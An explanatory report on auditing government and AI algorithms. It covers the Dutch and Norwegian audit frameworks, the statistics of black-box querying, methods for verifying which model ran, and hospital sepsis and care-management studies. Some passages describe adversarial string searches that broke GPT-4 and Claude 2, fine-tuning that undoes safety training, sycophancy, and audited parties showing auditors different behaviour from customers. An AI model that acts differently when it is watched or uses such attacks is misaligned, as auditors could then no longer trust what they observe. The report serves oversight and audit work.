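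For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit started from its 2021 analysis, added new information from several sources, and compared each algorithm with the framework. It reported that three met all the basic requirements and six did not.

Three of the nine algorithms passed the Netherlands Court of Audit's check. One matches traffic fines to vehicle registration numbers, another helps decide whether a driver is medically fit, and the third checks whether benefit payments are in order. Of the six that failed, the three used by the police, the Directorate-General for Migration and the National Office for Identity Data missed the requirements on several counts. The other three handle housing benefit, state pensions and pandemic support for businesses, and the only problem the Court reported with them was weak IT general controls.

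Six of the nine organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. These must be the same six that failed, since an organisation with that gap could hardly have met every requirement. In half of the failures, the main reported fault had little to do with the algorithm itself, and a payroll system with the same gap would also have failed. The gap still matters because someone with unauthorised access could corrupt or delete the records used to decide whether a tenant gets housing benefit.

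### A traffic fine and a passport photograph

The Central Judicial Collection Agency met all the requirements. Its algorithm links a speeding car's registration number to an address so that the fine goes to the right person. This is one of the simpler algorithms of the nine, and every case has a correct answer that an official can look up. People who receive somebody else's fine are also likely to complain.

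An auditor who wanted direct evidence about the fines could get it cheaply. Suppose they draw 300 fines at random, look up each address by hand, and find no mistakes. If 1 per cent or more of all fines went astray, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be at most 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5 per cent. The auditor could then be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. (In a million fines, that could still mean nearly 10,000 wrong addresses.)

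The National Office for Identity Data uses an algorithm to assess the quality of passport photographs. It had outsourced the software's development and management without agreeing with the supplier on who was responsible for what, and it had not assessed the consequences for data protection. Most seriously, it couldn't independently verify that the algorithm judged photographs correctly, and the Court warned that this could lead to discrimination.

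The Court warned of a risk but did not report that the algorithm rejected good photographs of any group more often than others. If the supplier had trained it on few people with dark skin, for example, it might misjudge their photographs more often, and the Office would have had no way of knowing.

To find out, the auditors could have asked trained officials to pick photographs that meet the rules, sorted them by skin tone, and run them through the algorithm. Suppose it wrongly rejected 2 of 100 photographs of light-skinned people and 4 of 100 of dark-skinned people. That difference could easily be chance. If it wrongly rejected 20 and 40 out of 1,000 instead, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1 per cent of the time. The auditors would not need the supplier's code or parameters, only enough photographs and a way to submit them. They would also need people who can judge the photographs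 independently, which the Office would have had to arrange anyway to check its supplier.

### What documents could reveal

An auditor can find most of the problems the Court reported by reading documents and talking to people. The right-hand column below is based on the nature of each finding, not on the Court's own classification.

| Finding | Organisation | Evidence that could reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
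| No agreement on who is responsible for what | Identity Data; Migration | Contracts, interviews |
| No assessment of data protection | Identity Data | A request for the document |
| No independent check of the algorithm's judgements | Identity Data | Interviews, a request for test results |
| No check for bias | Police | Interviews, a request for test results |
| No knowledge of which staff have access | All six that failed | Interviews, confirmed against the system's user accounts |
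| IT general controls not in order | Housing benefit, state pensions, business support | Account lists, settings and logs from the system |

The first four are missing checks or agreements. A generalist can identify these gaps quite confidently, because an organisation that has tested for bias, for example, will normally be eager to show the results. Finding the last two requires examining the systems, but an ordinary IT auditor can do that without knowing machine learning.

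None of the six findings required anyone to rerun a model. The Court found, for example, that the police had no check for bias in their Criminality Anticipation System, which forecasts where and when incidents are likely. Testing whether the forecasts are actually biased would require the underlying crime records and a way to correct for patrol patterns, since police record more offences where they patrol. This would take specialists, and their answer might well be disputed.

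In the audit risk model, the framework mainly provides evidence about control risk, because it covers the organisation's own checks. A failure on the list is therefore good evidence that the organisation could be missing faults, but not that the faults exist, and switching the algorithm off may not help. The Court noted that after the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

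After the audit, the State Secretary for Digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. But the Netherlands Court of Audit called the responses from the police and the migration service "particularly worrying", because they seemed to conflict with the state secretary's intentions.

### Does an algorithm have to be a black box?

The Court's view is that algorithms needn't be black boxes to an auditor, although critics often call them that because outsiders can't see how they reach a decision. Before the Court published the framework, its auditors tried it on three algorithms, ranging from relatively simple decision trees to neural networks for facial recognition. Meijer-van Leijsen and colleagues report that the auditors could assess the risks of all three.

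This is plausible if "assess the risks" means what it meant in the 2022 audit. No one can read a neural network's parameters like a set of rules, but auditors can inspect its purpose, training data, test results and list of users. They rely on outside-the-box access, which lets them understand how the organisation manages the model, though they may still not know why the model rejected a particular photograph.

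The systems the Court saw were also mostly simple. For the 2021 report, ministries and agencies sent dozens of algorithms at its request, and the auditors found none that was fully self-learning. The organisations chose what to send, so they may have left out some that were. The Court said that if algorithms became self-learning, and so more complex, staff would be less involved in decisions and the algorithms would have to meet stricter quality standards.

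A more serious objection is that an organisation can meet every basic requirement while its algorithm makes inaccurate or unfair decisions. The driver-fitness system passed, but to know whether it clears people who shouldn't be driving, an auditor would have to give a sample of its cases to doctors and compare their conclusions with the system's. A requirement to monitor performance isn't enough either, because an organisation can honestly report a wrong accuracy figure, as the invented bank did.

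In *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*, Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe (2025) review the framework's second version, from 2024. They consider it very detailed, but object that it doesn't cover the effects on human rights in general and that it groups bias with various other issues under "model and data". They would examine bias and fairness separately from robustness and safety.

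The Court's focus on controls is reasonable. A test of accuracy describes one version of a model on one set of data, and may be out of date within a year. An organisation that knows who is responsible for a model, controls access to it and regularly looks for bias has some chance of catching later faults too. Checking controls also let the Court cover nine organisations in one audit, which would have been difficult if specialists had rebuilt each system. Still, a pass on the Court's list justifies much more confidence in the controls than in the decisions. For the decisions, a pass is closer to limited assurance, since the auditors found nothing wrong but didn't measure the error rate.

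The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a comparable framework in 2021. Its four parts are governance, data, performance and monitoring, and each lists key practices with questions and procedures for auditors. Performance and monitoring are main headings there, whereas the Dutch framework includes them under "model and data", so an American auditor is less likely to finish without asking how well a system works. But the auditor can still answer those questions from the agency's own figures. The American framework has less separate material on privacy, a subject for which the Dutch auditors drew largely on European data protection law.

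### Norway's scores for fairness

The National Audit Office of Norway combined the white paper and the Dutch framework into a single list for its audit *The use of artificial intelligence in the central government* (2024). The audit covers central government as a whole and includes case studies of four systems: three that government bodies developed in-house and a fourth that helps with medical diagnosis.

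The list, set out in the National Audit Office of Norway's *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, includes specific checks for fairness. The auditors compare how often a system misclassifies people in different groups, such as how many women and men it wrongly selects for an inspection. They can also change only a person's gender and see whether the result changes, although they warn that other inputs, such as vocational education, may be related to gender. They do not accept that leaving out gender or ethnicity is enough to make a system fair.

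The scoring is weaker, because a system can discriminate and still score well on equal treatment. Auditors rate each requirement low, medium or high, which counts as 0, 0.5 or 1, and then calculate a percentage for each principle. Equal treatment has six questions. Five are about the safeguards, the data and the documentation, and the sixth is whether the data and model lead to discrimination. A system that a government body bought from a supplier could score high on the first five and low on the sixth, and receive 5 ÷ 6 = 83 per cent. The Norwegian office presents the percentage as an "activity level", not a grade for fairness, and notes that a low or medium rating may be enough for some systems. A reader who sees only the percentage could easily miss this.

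### Wider audits and newer checklists

Much of the later work by audit offices has covered more systems without examining each one more deeply. For the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems that they used or had used. For more than half of these, they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. Only 5 per cent, or about 22 systems, were in the public Algorithm Register. The Court also concluded that the organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. Any audit that relies on an organisation's own classification to decide which systems to examine may therefore miss the ones that most need attention.

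EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), from the European association of audit offices, is broader still. Twelve offices, led by Israel's, used a common set of more than 92 questions to compare how well prepared their countries were for AI. Fewer than half of the countries reported a clearly defined AI budget. All had a body responsible for oversight, but only about half had published guidelines. The auditors found that governments were introducing AI faster than they could prove its effects, and that commitments to ethics often came without "consistent, testable assurance". These findings are about national policy and don't show whether any particular system works.

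Every country in that audit also reported a shortage of AI experts, and audit offices have the same problem. The OECD's *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit*, which draws on consultations with 15 audit institutions about their own use of AI, lists limited technical expertise among the main obstacles. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Sector Auditing* (Genaro-Moya, López-Hernández and Godz, 2025) reports that less than 1 per cent of American graduates specialising in AI choose a government job. An office that can't hire specialists will find it hard to go beyond the white paper's baseline audit.

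Audit offices continue to write guides that their existing staff can use. The National Audit Office's *AI auditing tool* is a newer catalogue by the same five countries and Brazil. It gives auditors checklists for each stage of a system's life, with separate headings for evaluation before launch, control of later changes, and monitoring in live use.

The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Artificial Intelligence Audit Guide*, published in May 2026, groups the AI lifecycle into planning, development and operation so that auditors can assess risks without in-depth technical knowledge. In its running example, a government body wants software to pre-select job applications. The plan requires the software to get at least 90 per cent of them right. The trained model reaches 85 per cent on the test data and goes into use with an alarm that sounds if accuracy falls below 80 per cent. Unless those percentages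 measure different things, the system missed its target before launch, and the alarm would not have sounded for that shortfall. An auditor with no technical training could find this by comparing the documents that give the three percentages.

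## What an auditor can learn by querying a model and nothing more

An auditor with only black-box access can send the model inputs and read its answers, but can't ask for documents or question staff as the Dutch and Norwegian auditors could. The evidence from these queries doesn't depend on what the company says about itself. How much confidence it justifies depends on how many queries the auditor sends, where the inputs come from, and whether customers get the same model. The auditor can't establish that last point through queries alone.

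### No failures in 300 queries

Suppose a bank runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions about their loans, and an auditor counts any wrong amount or date as a failure. The auditor sends *n* questions, picked at random from those customers really ask, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. The auditor looks for the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

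(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. After 300 answers, all correct, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, as with the 300 traffic fines. A single failure among the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6 per cent. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 answers, all correct.

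Rare failures are much harder to catch. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 queries has only a 9.5 per cent chance of appearing in a test of 10,000, because 1 − 0.99999^10,000 = 0.095. If the chatbot answers 50,000 questions a day, customers will encounter that failure about once every two days on average. The auditor needs about 300,000 queries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and may not be able to send that many. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that the usage limits on a commercial service can be too low for statistically significant results.

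### Comparing two groups

Detecting a gap between two groups also takes more than 300 queries. Suppose the bank's loan model approves 50 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another. Each sample has its own random error, and the auditor has to tell a real gap of five points from that noise. A common choice is a two-sided test with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap if it exists. The number of cases needed in each group is then:

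n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a gap half as large requires about four times as many cases, roughly 6,300 per group. With only 300 per group, the auditor would detect the five-point gap less than a quarter of the time.

In the other three-quarters of cases, the auditor would report no statistically significant difference, and many readers would take that to mean the model is fair. Cen and Alur point out that a significance test can reject a presumption but can't confirm it. They conclude that the choice of presumption decides who gains from a lack of evidence. A company has no reason to provide more data if the auditor presumes that its model complies, but has to supply enough evidence to overturn the presumption if the auditor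 presumes that it doesn't. For example, 100 correct answers would let the bank show only that its chatbot's failure rate is below 3 per cent, so if the standard were 1 per cent, the bank would have a reason to allow more queries.

Auditors usually make more than one comparison, which raises the chance of a false alarm. In 20 independent comparisons at the 5 per cent significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent even if the model treats everyone alike.

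### Where the inputs come from

These figures hold only if the auditor tests a representative sample of the inputs the system receives in real use. Suppose the auditor writes 300 questions in English and the chatbot gets them all right, but one customer in ten writes in Polish, and the chatbot fails on a fifth of those questions. The real failure rate is then at least 2 per cent, twice the limit the auditor calculated. Asking another 3,000 questions in English would make the auditor more confident without detecting the failures in Polish.

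A random sample of 300 questions would include about 30 in Polish. If the chatbot answered all of them correctly, the upper limit on its error rate for Polish speakers alone would still be nearly 10 per cent. An auditor who wants to reassure a small group of customers has to sample that group separately.

Cen and Alur make the same point formally. Without an assumption about how the inputs arise, an audit's rates of false alarms and missed faults are undefined. The obvious source for a realistic sample is the company's logs, but black-box access doesn't include them. An auditor with only that access therefore can't rely on even the 3/n rule without recruiting real customers or finding a good public record of what people ask.

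An auditor who mainly wants to find failures does better to choose each query in light of earlier answers than to sample at random. Cen and Alur note that this makes a test more likely to detect a fault without raising the rate of false alarms. But five failures in 300 questions chosen this way don't show how often customers encounter failures. An auditor who wants both to find failures and to estimate how common they are needs two sets of queries, and should report the results separately.

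### Changing one attribute

In a paired query, the auditor submits the same application twice and changes one attribute, such as the applicant's sex. Clark's grid of 27 made-up applicants contains many such pairs. Because the two applications are otherwise identical, differences between applicants don't add noise as they did in the group comparison. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, a single pair with different decisions proves that sex affected the result for that applicant. If 300 representative pairs show no change, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the share of applicants affected. A chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the auditor has to repeat each query to separate the effect of the attribute from chance.

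Paired queries can miss discrimination through a proxy variable entirely. Suppose the loan model doesn't use ethnicity but approves 60 per cent of applicants from the north of a city and 40 per cent from the south. Three-quarters of one ethnic group live in the north, and three-quarters of another live in the south. The approval rates are then:

- 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55 per cent for the group that lives mostly in the north
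- 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 40 = 45 per cent for the group that lives mostly in the south

An auditor who changes only an applicant's ethnicity will find no difference, however many pairs they test. Comparing about 390 realistic applicants from each group would probably reveal the ten-point gap, but only if the auditor knew the applicants' ethnicity and where they lived. The auditor could also change the postcode and see that it affects the result, but that wouldn't show whether people in the south really repay less often.

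Conversely, a model might mark women down but still approve both sexes at the same rate because the women who apply happen to have higher incomes. Paired queries would reveal this bias, which a comparison of approval rates would miss. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have biases in its underlying reasoning.

### What deeper access adds

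This warning is part of a larger argument by Casper and colleagues that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Queries can show that a failure exists, but no finite number of them can rule out failures unless the auditor makes further assumptions. This limit matters more for some of the criteria that Cen and Alur define than for others. The gap between two groups' approval rates depends on averages, which a random sample estimates well. The worst harm a model could do is a maximum over all possible inputs, and the worst answer in a sample shows only that the maximum is at least that bad. A rule that similar people must get similar treatment is hard to verify for the same reason, because it limits the difference in treatment for every possible pair of people.

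With white-box access, the auditor can search for the worst case more directly by using the parameters to calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would move the model towards or away from a failure. The auditor changes the input in the most promising direction and repeats. Without the parameters, the auditor has to estimate the gradient from the model's answers. Estimating it one input number at a time for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes more than 150,000 queries for a single step, though more efficient methods need fewer.

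The search is less direct for language models because words can't change by tiny amounts. But it can still find strings of apparent gibberish that cause failures and that a human tester would almost certainly never try. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from a search of this kind on an openly available model. An auditor with black-box access can reuse such attacks, although they don't always work on a different model.

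White-box access also lets the auditor study the model's internal values. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. By querying alone, an auditor can ask questions as a conservative and as a liberal and compare the answers, but may miss the topics on which the answers differ. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether a simple program can tell from the internal values which kind of user is asking. If it can't, that is some evidence that the model won't adapt its answers to the user's politics on any topic, though the model might hold the information in a form the program can't read.

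An auditor who can train the model further may bring out abilities that its developers tried to suppress. Training on a few new examples can undo safety training, so a model that refuses all dangerous requests may still contain the knowledge needed to fulfil them.

Outside-the-box access adds information about how the model came about and how people use it:

- Code and documentation save the auditor from rebuilding tests that the developers spent weeks setting up.
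- Details of the method reveal shortcuts, such as having an unrepresentative group of people rate the model's answers.
- Training data let the auditor trace a fault to its source. Audits of widely used datasets have found hateful and illegal material that others had overlooked.
- Internal test results show what the developers have already covered, so the auditor can test something else.
- Deployment details help the auditor judge who might suffer from a failure.

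Casper and colleagues base their argument on how these methods work and on earlier research, not on a comparison of whole audits. Later experiments have measured some of the difference.

### Why Cen and Alur start with queries

Cen and Alur seem to disagree, arguing that black-box access is the minimum an auditor needs. They consider giving the auditor only the training data, the training procedure or the model's design without its parameters. None of these determines what the finished model does, because the same data or procedure can produce many different models. Only the finished model's answers are direct evidence of its behaviour. They compare querying a model to crash-testing a car. Black-box tests also protect the company's trade secrets, and a regulator can use the same test on any model that takes the same kinds of input.

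Cen and Alur do see a use for access beyond queries. Around 2017, the formula behind Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's own data scientists later found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the formula could have asked the company much earlier to justify the weighting. Queries might have shown that the feed was full of angry posts, but not why.

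The two papers' main claims are compatible, because black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. An auditor with white-box access can also query the model, so they have everything Cen and Alur require. Cen and Alur also accept that queries can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Brundage and colleagues combine the two positions for AI companies, treating black-box access as the minimum for reasonable or high assurance and expecting high-stakes questions to need more access.

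Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues mainly about what to do when a company offers only black-box access. Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need access to the entire development process, since an audit that has to work for many systems can't be tailored to each one. They also consider broad access a risk to the company. Casper and colleagues fear that black-box audits will become the norm and that weak ones do harm by creating unwarranted trust. They think secure arrangements can reduce the risk of leaks to about the level companies already accept from their own staff.

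Much of this disagreement goes away once the criterion is clear. If a regulator wants to know whether approval rates differ by more than five points, queries and a realistic sample are enough. If a company claims that its model can't help anyone build a weapon, the claim is about the most help any query could get from the model, and a few thousand refusals are weak evidence for it. Charnock and colleagues similarly match the depth of access to the stakes. They suggest black-box access might be enough for a minor update, and grey-box access with substantial information for a model with a significant jump in abilities. White-box access with comprehensive information might suit a step change in abilities, or an audit whose results determine whether the model is released.

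*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes an academic consensus that deeper access allows more scrutiny. It does not specify which tests require which level of access.

### Which model answered?

The results of a black-box audit are sure to match how a system would behave in practice only if the auditor queried the same system that customers use. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they write that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to that behavior, and they leave the problem of ensuring that the auditor queries the same system to future work.

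The system an auditor queries and the one customers use can differ for innocent reasons. The invented bank had added rules on top of its loan model, so an auditor who queried the model alone would have seen approvals where customers got refusals. Companies also update their models or run compressed versions to save money. An audited party could also deliberately give auditors different answers from those it gives customers.

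The problem is common among companies that resell access to other developers' models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 services from three unofficial resellers, and 11 of them failed a check of the model's identity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent on a set of medical questions through Google's own service, but only about 37 per cent through the resellers. An auditor who had used one of these resellers would have reported that Google's model did badly, and would probably have been wrong. The failure rate is for unofficial resellers and can't be applied to developers' own services.

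### Comparing answers with a reference

An auditor can use statistical patterns in a model's answers to identify it. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare a service with a copy of the model they know to be genuine. They collect about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from both, then count how often two answers have the same text in the same position. If the service runs the genuine model, answers from the two sources should match about as often as answers from the same source. When Gao and colleagues made known changes to several models, such as compressing them, the test typically detected the change 77 per cent of the time.

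They then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar each. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's released model. The test doesn't show why they differed. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists legitimate choices that change a model's answers, such as how much randomness to allow, which default instructions to add and which software to run it on. Providers rarely document these choices, so an auditor with a single reference copy can wrongly conclude that a provider is running a different model.

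An auditor without a genuine copy of a closed model can still compare the audited model with the public one by saving the answers from the audit and later sending the same prompts as an ordinary customer. If the answers match, the two models probably behave alike, at least on those prompts. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match is evidence of a model's identity but doesn't prove it, and that a pass covers only the period of the test.

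### Bringing the auditor to the model

Casper and colleagues propose secure rooms on the company's premises, where auditors have full white-box access but can't take the model away. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. In such a room, an auditor can calculate a hash of the model, a short code that changes if any parameter changes, and compare it with the hash of the model on the servers that customers use. A match is much stronger evidence that customers are using the audited model than similar answers would be, though it holds only until the next update.

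On-site audits take up company staff time and depend on the company's cooperation. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes them as preferable to remote audits but hard to require across borders, since governments may fear espionage and no international body has the authority to inspect AI. It recommends voluntary visits for now. Even remote auditors get little time. According to Charnock and colleagues, the outside evaluators Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

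A secure enclave offers some of the same protection remotely. It is an isolated part of a computer whose hardware encrypts everything inside, so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter it. The chip also signs a statement of which software the enclave has loaded, and outsiders can check the signature. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to link the audit to the live service. The company loads its encrypted model and the auditor loads encrypted tests. The enclave runs the tests and publishes the result with a hash of the model. When customers later use the service, another enclave confirms that it holds a model with the same hash and attaches a certificate to each answer.

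*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which the UK institute tested an Anthropic model in an enclave set up by the non-profit OpenMined. The setup hid the institute's biology questions from Anthropic and the model's parameters from the institute. The test took under two hours once everything was in place. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports a similar test of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with private questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons.

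Early prototypes were expensive. Schnabl and colleagues ran a small Llama model in an enclave on ordinary processors at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of text), about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a graphics chip. They reported a ratio of 21.7, which matches the ordinary processors without the enclave.

Newer graphics chips have enclaves built in. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that using one slowed Nvidia's H100 by 4 to 8 per cent. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of 1 to 3 per cent on the newer B200 with careful configuration, including about 1.5 per cent for a model with 229 billion parameters, but 30 to 40 per cent with standard software settings. Asad and Grunseid work for a company in this business, and they measured speed without testing whether the protection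 holds.

Cost is no longer the main obstacle. Everyone still has to trust the maker of the chip, and companies have to build enclaves into their live services for customers to receive the certificates. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes a gap between the secure arrangements that are possible and those companies use.

### Proving which model ran

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chipmaker. The company publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the committed model produced that answer from that input. To produce the proof, the company rewrites the model's calculation as a large set of equations. The checking procedure tests these equations with random challenges, which a company that had used a different model would almost certainly fail.

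Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but making one can take far longer than running the model. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, cite a system that needs 803 seconds on one graphics chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. If each query took one such pass, the 300 queries needed to bound a failure rate at 1 per cent would take almost three days to prove. The 3,120 queries needed to compare two groups would take 29 days, and the 300,000 needed to bound a failure rate at one in 100,000 would take more than seven years. An auditor could shorten this time by using more chips or by asking for proofs of only a random selection of answers.

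These times are falling quickly. Xia and colleagues also list a commercial system that proves 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters. They caution that the figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different set-ups.

Methods that need less computation provide a weaker guarantee. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the company commits to a record of the whole calculation within milliseconds and then reveals the values along one path through it. By comparison, a full proof for a model with 7 billion parameters took 388 seconds. But the lighter proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and it discloses the parameters on the chosen path.

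A proof covers only the calculation the company committed to. If the invented bank committed to its loan model but left out the rule against applicants who had recently moved house, every proof would be valid, and the bank would still refuse those applicants even when the audited model approved them.

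## Two hospital models tested against what happened to patients

A hospital that uses a model has logs of the scores the live system gave to real patients, and medical records of what happened to those patients afterwards. An auditor limited to queries struggles to get either. The logged scores come from realistic inputs, and there is no doubt about which model produced them. Without needing the models' parameters, researchers in two well-known studies combined scores with medical records and found serious faults in models that many American hospitals were using.

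### A sepsis alarm that missed two cases in three

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that can damage organs, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems, released a model in 2018 to warn of sepsis. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, updated several times an hour, and staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before anyone had independently evaluated it, according to *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning.

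In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation, which is a test of a model on patients from outside the organisations that supplied its training data. They used records from 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019 to identify which patients had developed sepsis, then compared those outcomes with the model's scores.

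The Michigan team's main measure was the AUC, here the chance that a random patient with sepsis scored higher than a random patient without it. AUC is short for the area under a curve that plots the share of sepsis cases a model catches against the share of other patients it wrongly flags, as the alert threshold falls. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The team measured 0.63, whereas Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the university's account of the study, says Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

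An AUC covers every possible threshold, but a hospital has to pick one. At Michigan's threshold of 6, the results for every 1,000 stays were roughly these:

- 66 patients developed sepsis. The model flagged 22 of them and missed 44.
- The model flagged 181 patients in all, and 159 of them didn't have sepsis.

The model missed 67 per cent of cases, and staff had to check eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Flagging 18 per cent of patients at random would have caught 18 per cent of cases, so the model caught a little less than twice as many as chance would.

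The model helped even less than those figures suggest, because doctors had often noticed the sepsis themselves. Across the study, it flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who didn't get antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 patients it flagged. Healthcare Innovation, a trade publication, reports that 60 per cent of the patients the model missed still got timely antibiotics. Neither the model nor the staff caught the rest, nearly 700 people, in time.

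Jercich reported at the time, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that Epic disputed the findings. Singh, quoted by Malcom, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. An auditor who checked Epic's arithmetic would have found no errors. To find the problem from the documents, the auditor would have had to ask how Epic decided which patients had sepsis and when it began.

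### Scores from before and after treatment

If Singh's explanation is right, the model partly predicted what doctors were already doing. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 stays at the same university's hospitals. They evaluated the same model three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

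| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance before doctors began to act. One of its inputs was whether the patient was on antibiotics, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. This is a form of label leakage, in which a model's inputs reveal the answer it is supposed to predict.

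Part of the drop occurs because hospitals know less about a patient early in a stay. To estimate this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs and medical history but no doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they excluded scores from after treatment began. The AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, compared with 0.09 for the simple model, so the lack of early data may well account for more of the drop than the leakage does. Either way, the alerts were of little use when they could have changed a patient's treatment.

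Several validations at other hospitals also found the Epic sepsis model poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without, including *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), which tested it in two county emergency departments. A study of nine hospitals found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

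### Sicker patients with the same score

The second study examined a commercial algorithm that picks patients for high-risk care management, a programme that gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the scores and records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015. They also knew which inputs the algorithm used and what it was trained to predict.

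The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3 per cent of scores for the programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, although the algorithm rated them as equally in need of help. Recorded illnesses could be a biased measure, because a diagnosis requires a visit to a doctor, so Obermeyer and colleagues also compared test results. They found that Black patients had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

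The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted each patient's total medical costs in the following year, and did so about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they faced more barriers to care and received less of it. Accurate predictions of cost therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

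To test this explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, changing only the target. They tested each on patients they had kept out of training:

| Target | Share of Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs that the top 3% account for | Share of all active chronic illnesses that the top 3% account for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
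| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent, and the new model was only somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. The study's better-known figure, a rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which wouldn't be available to a model making predictions in advance. The smaller rise is therefore a better guide to what a new target could achieve.

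Doctors had the final say on who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores. An auditor therefore could not have relied on the doctors' involvement as a sufficient safeguard.

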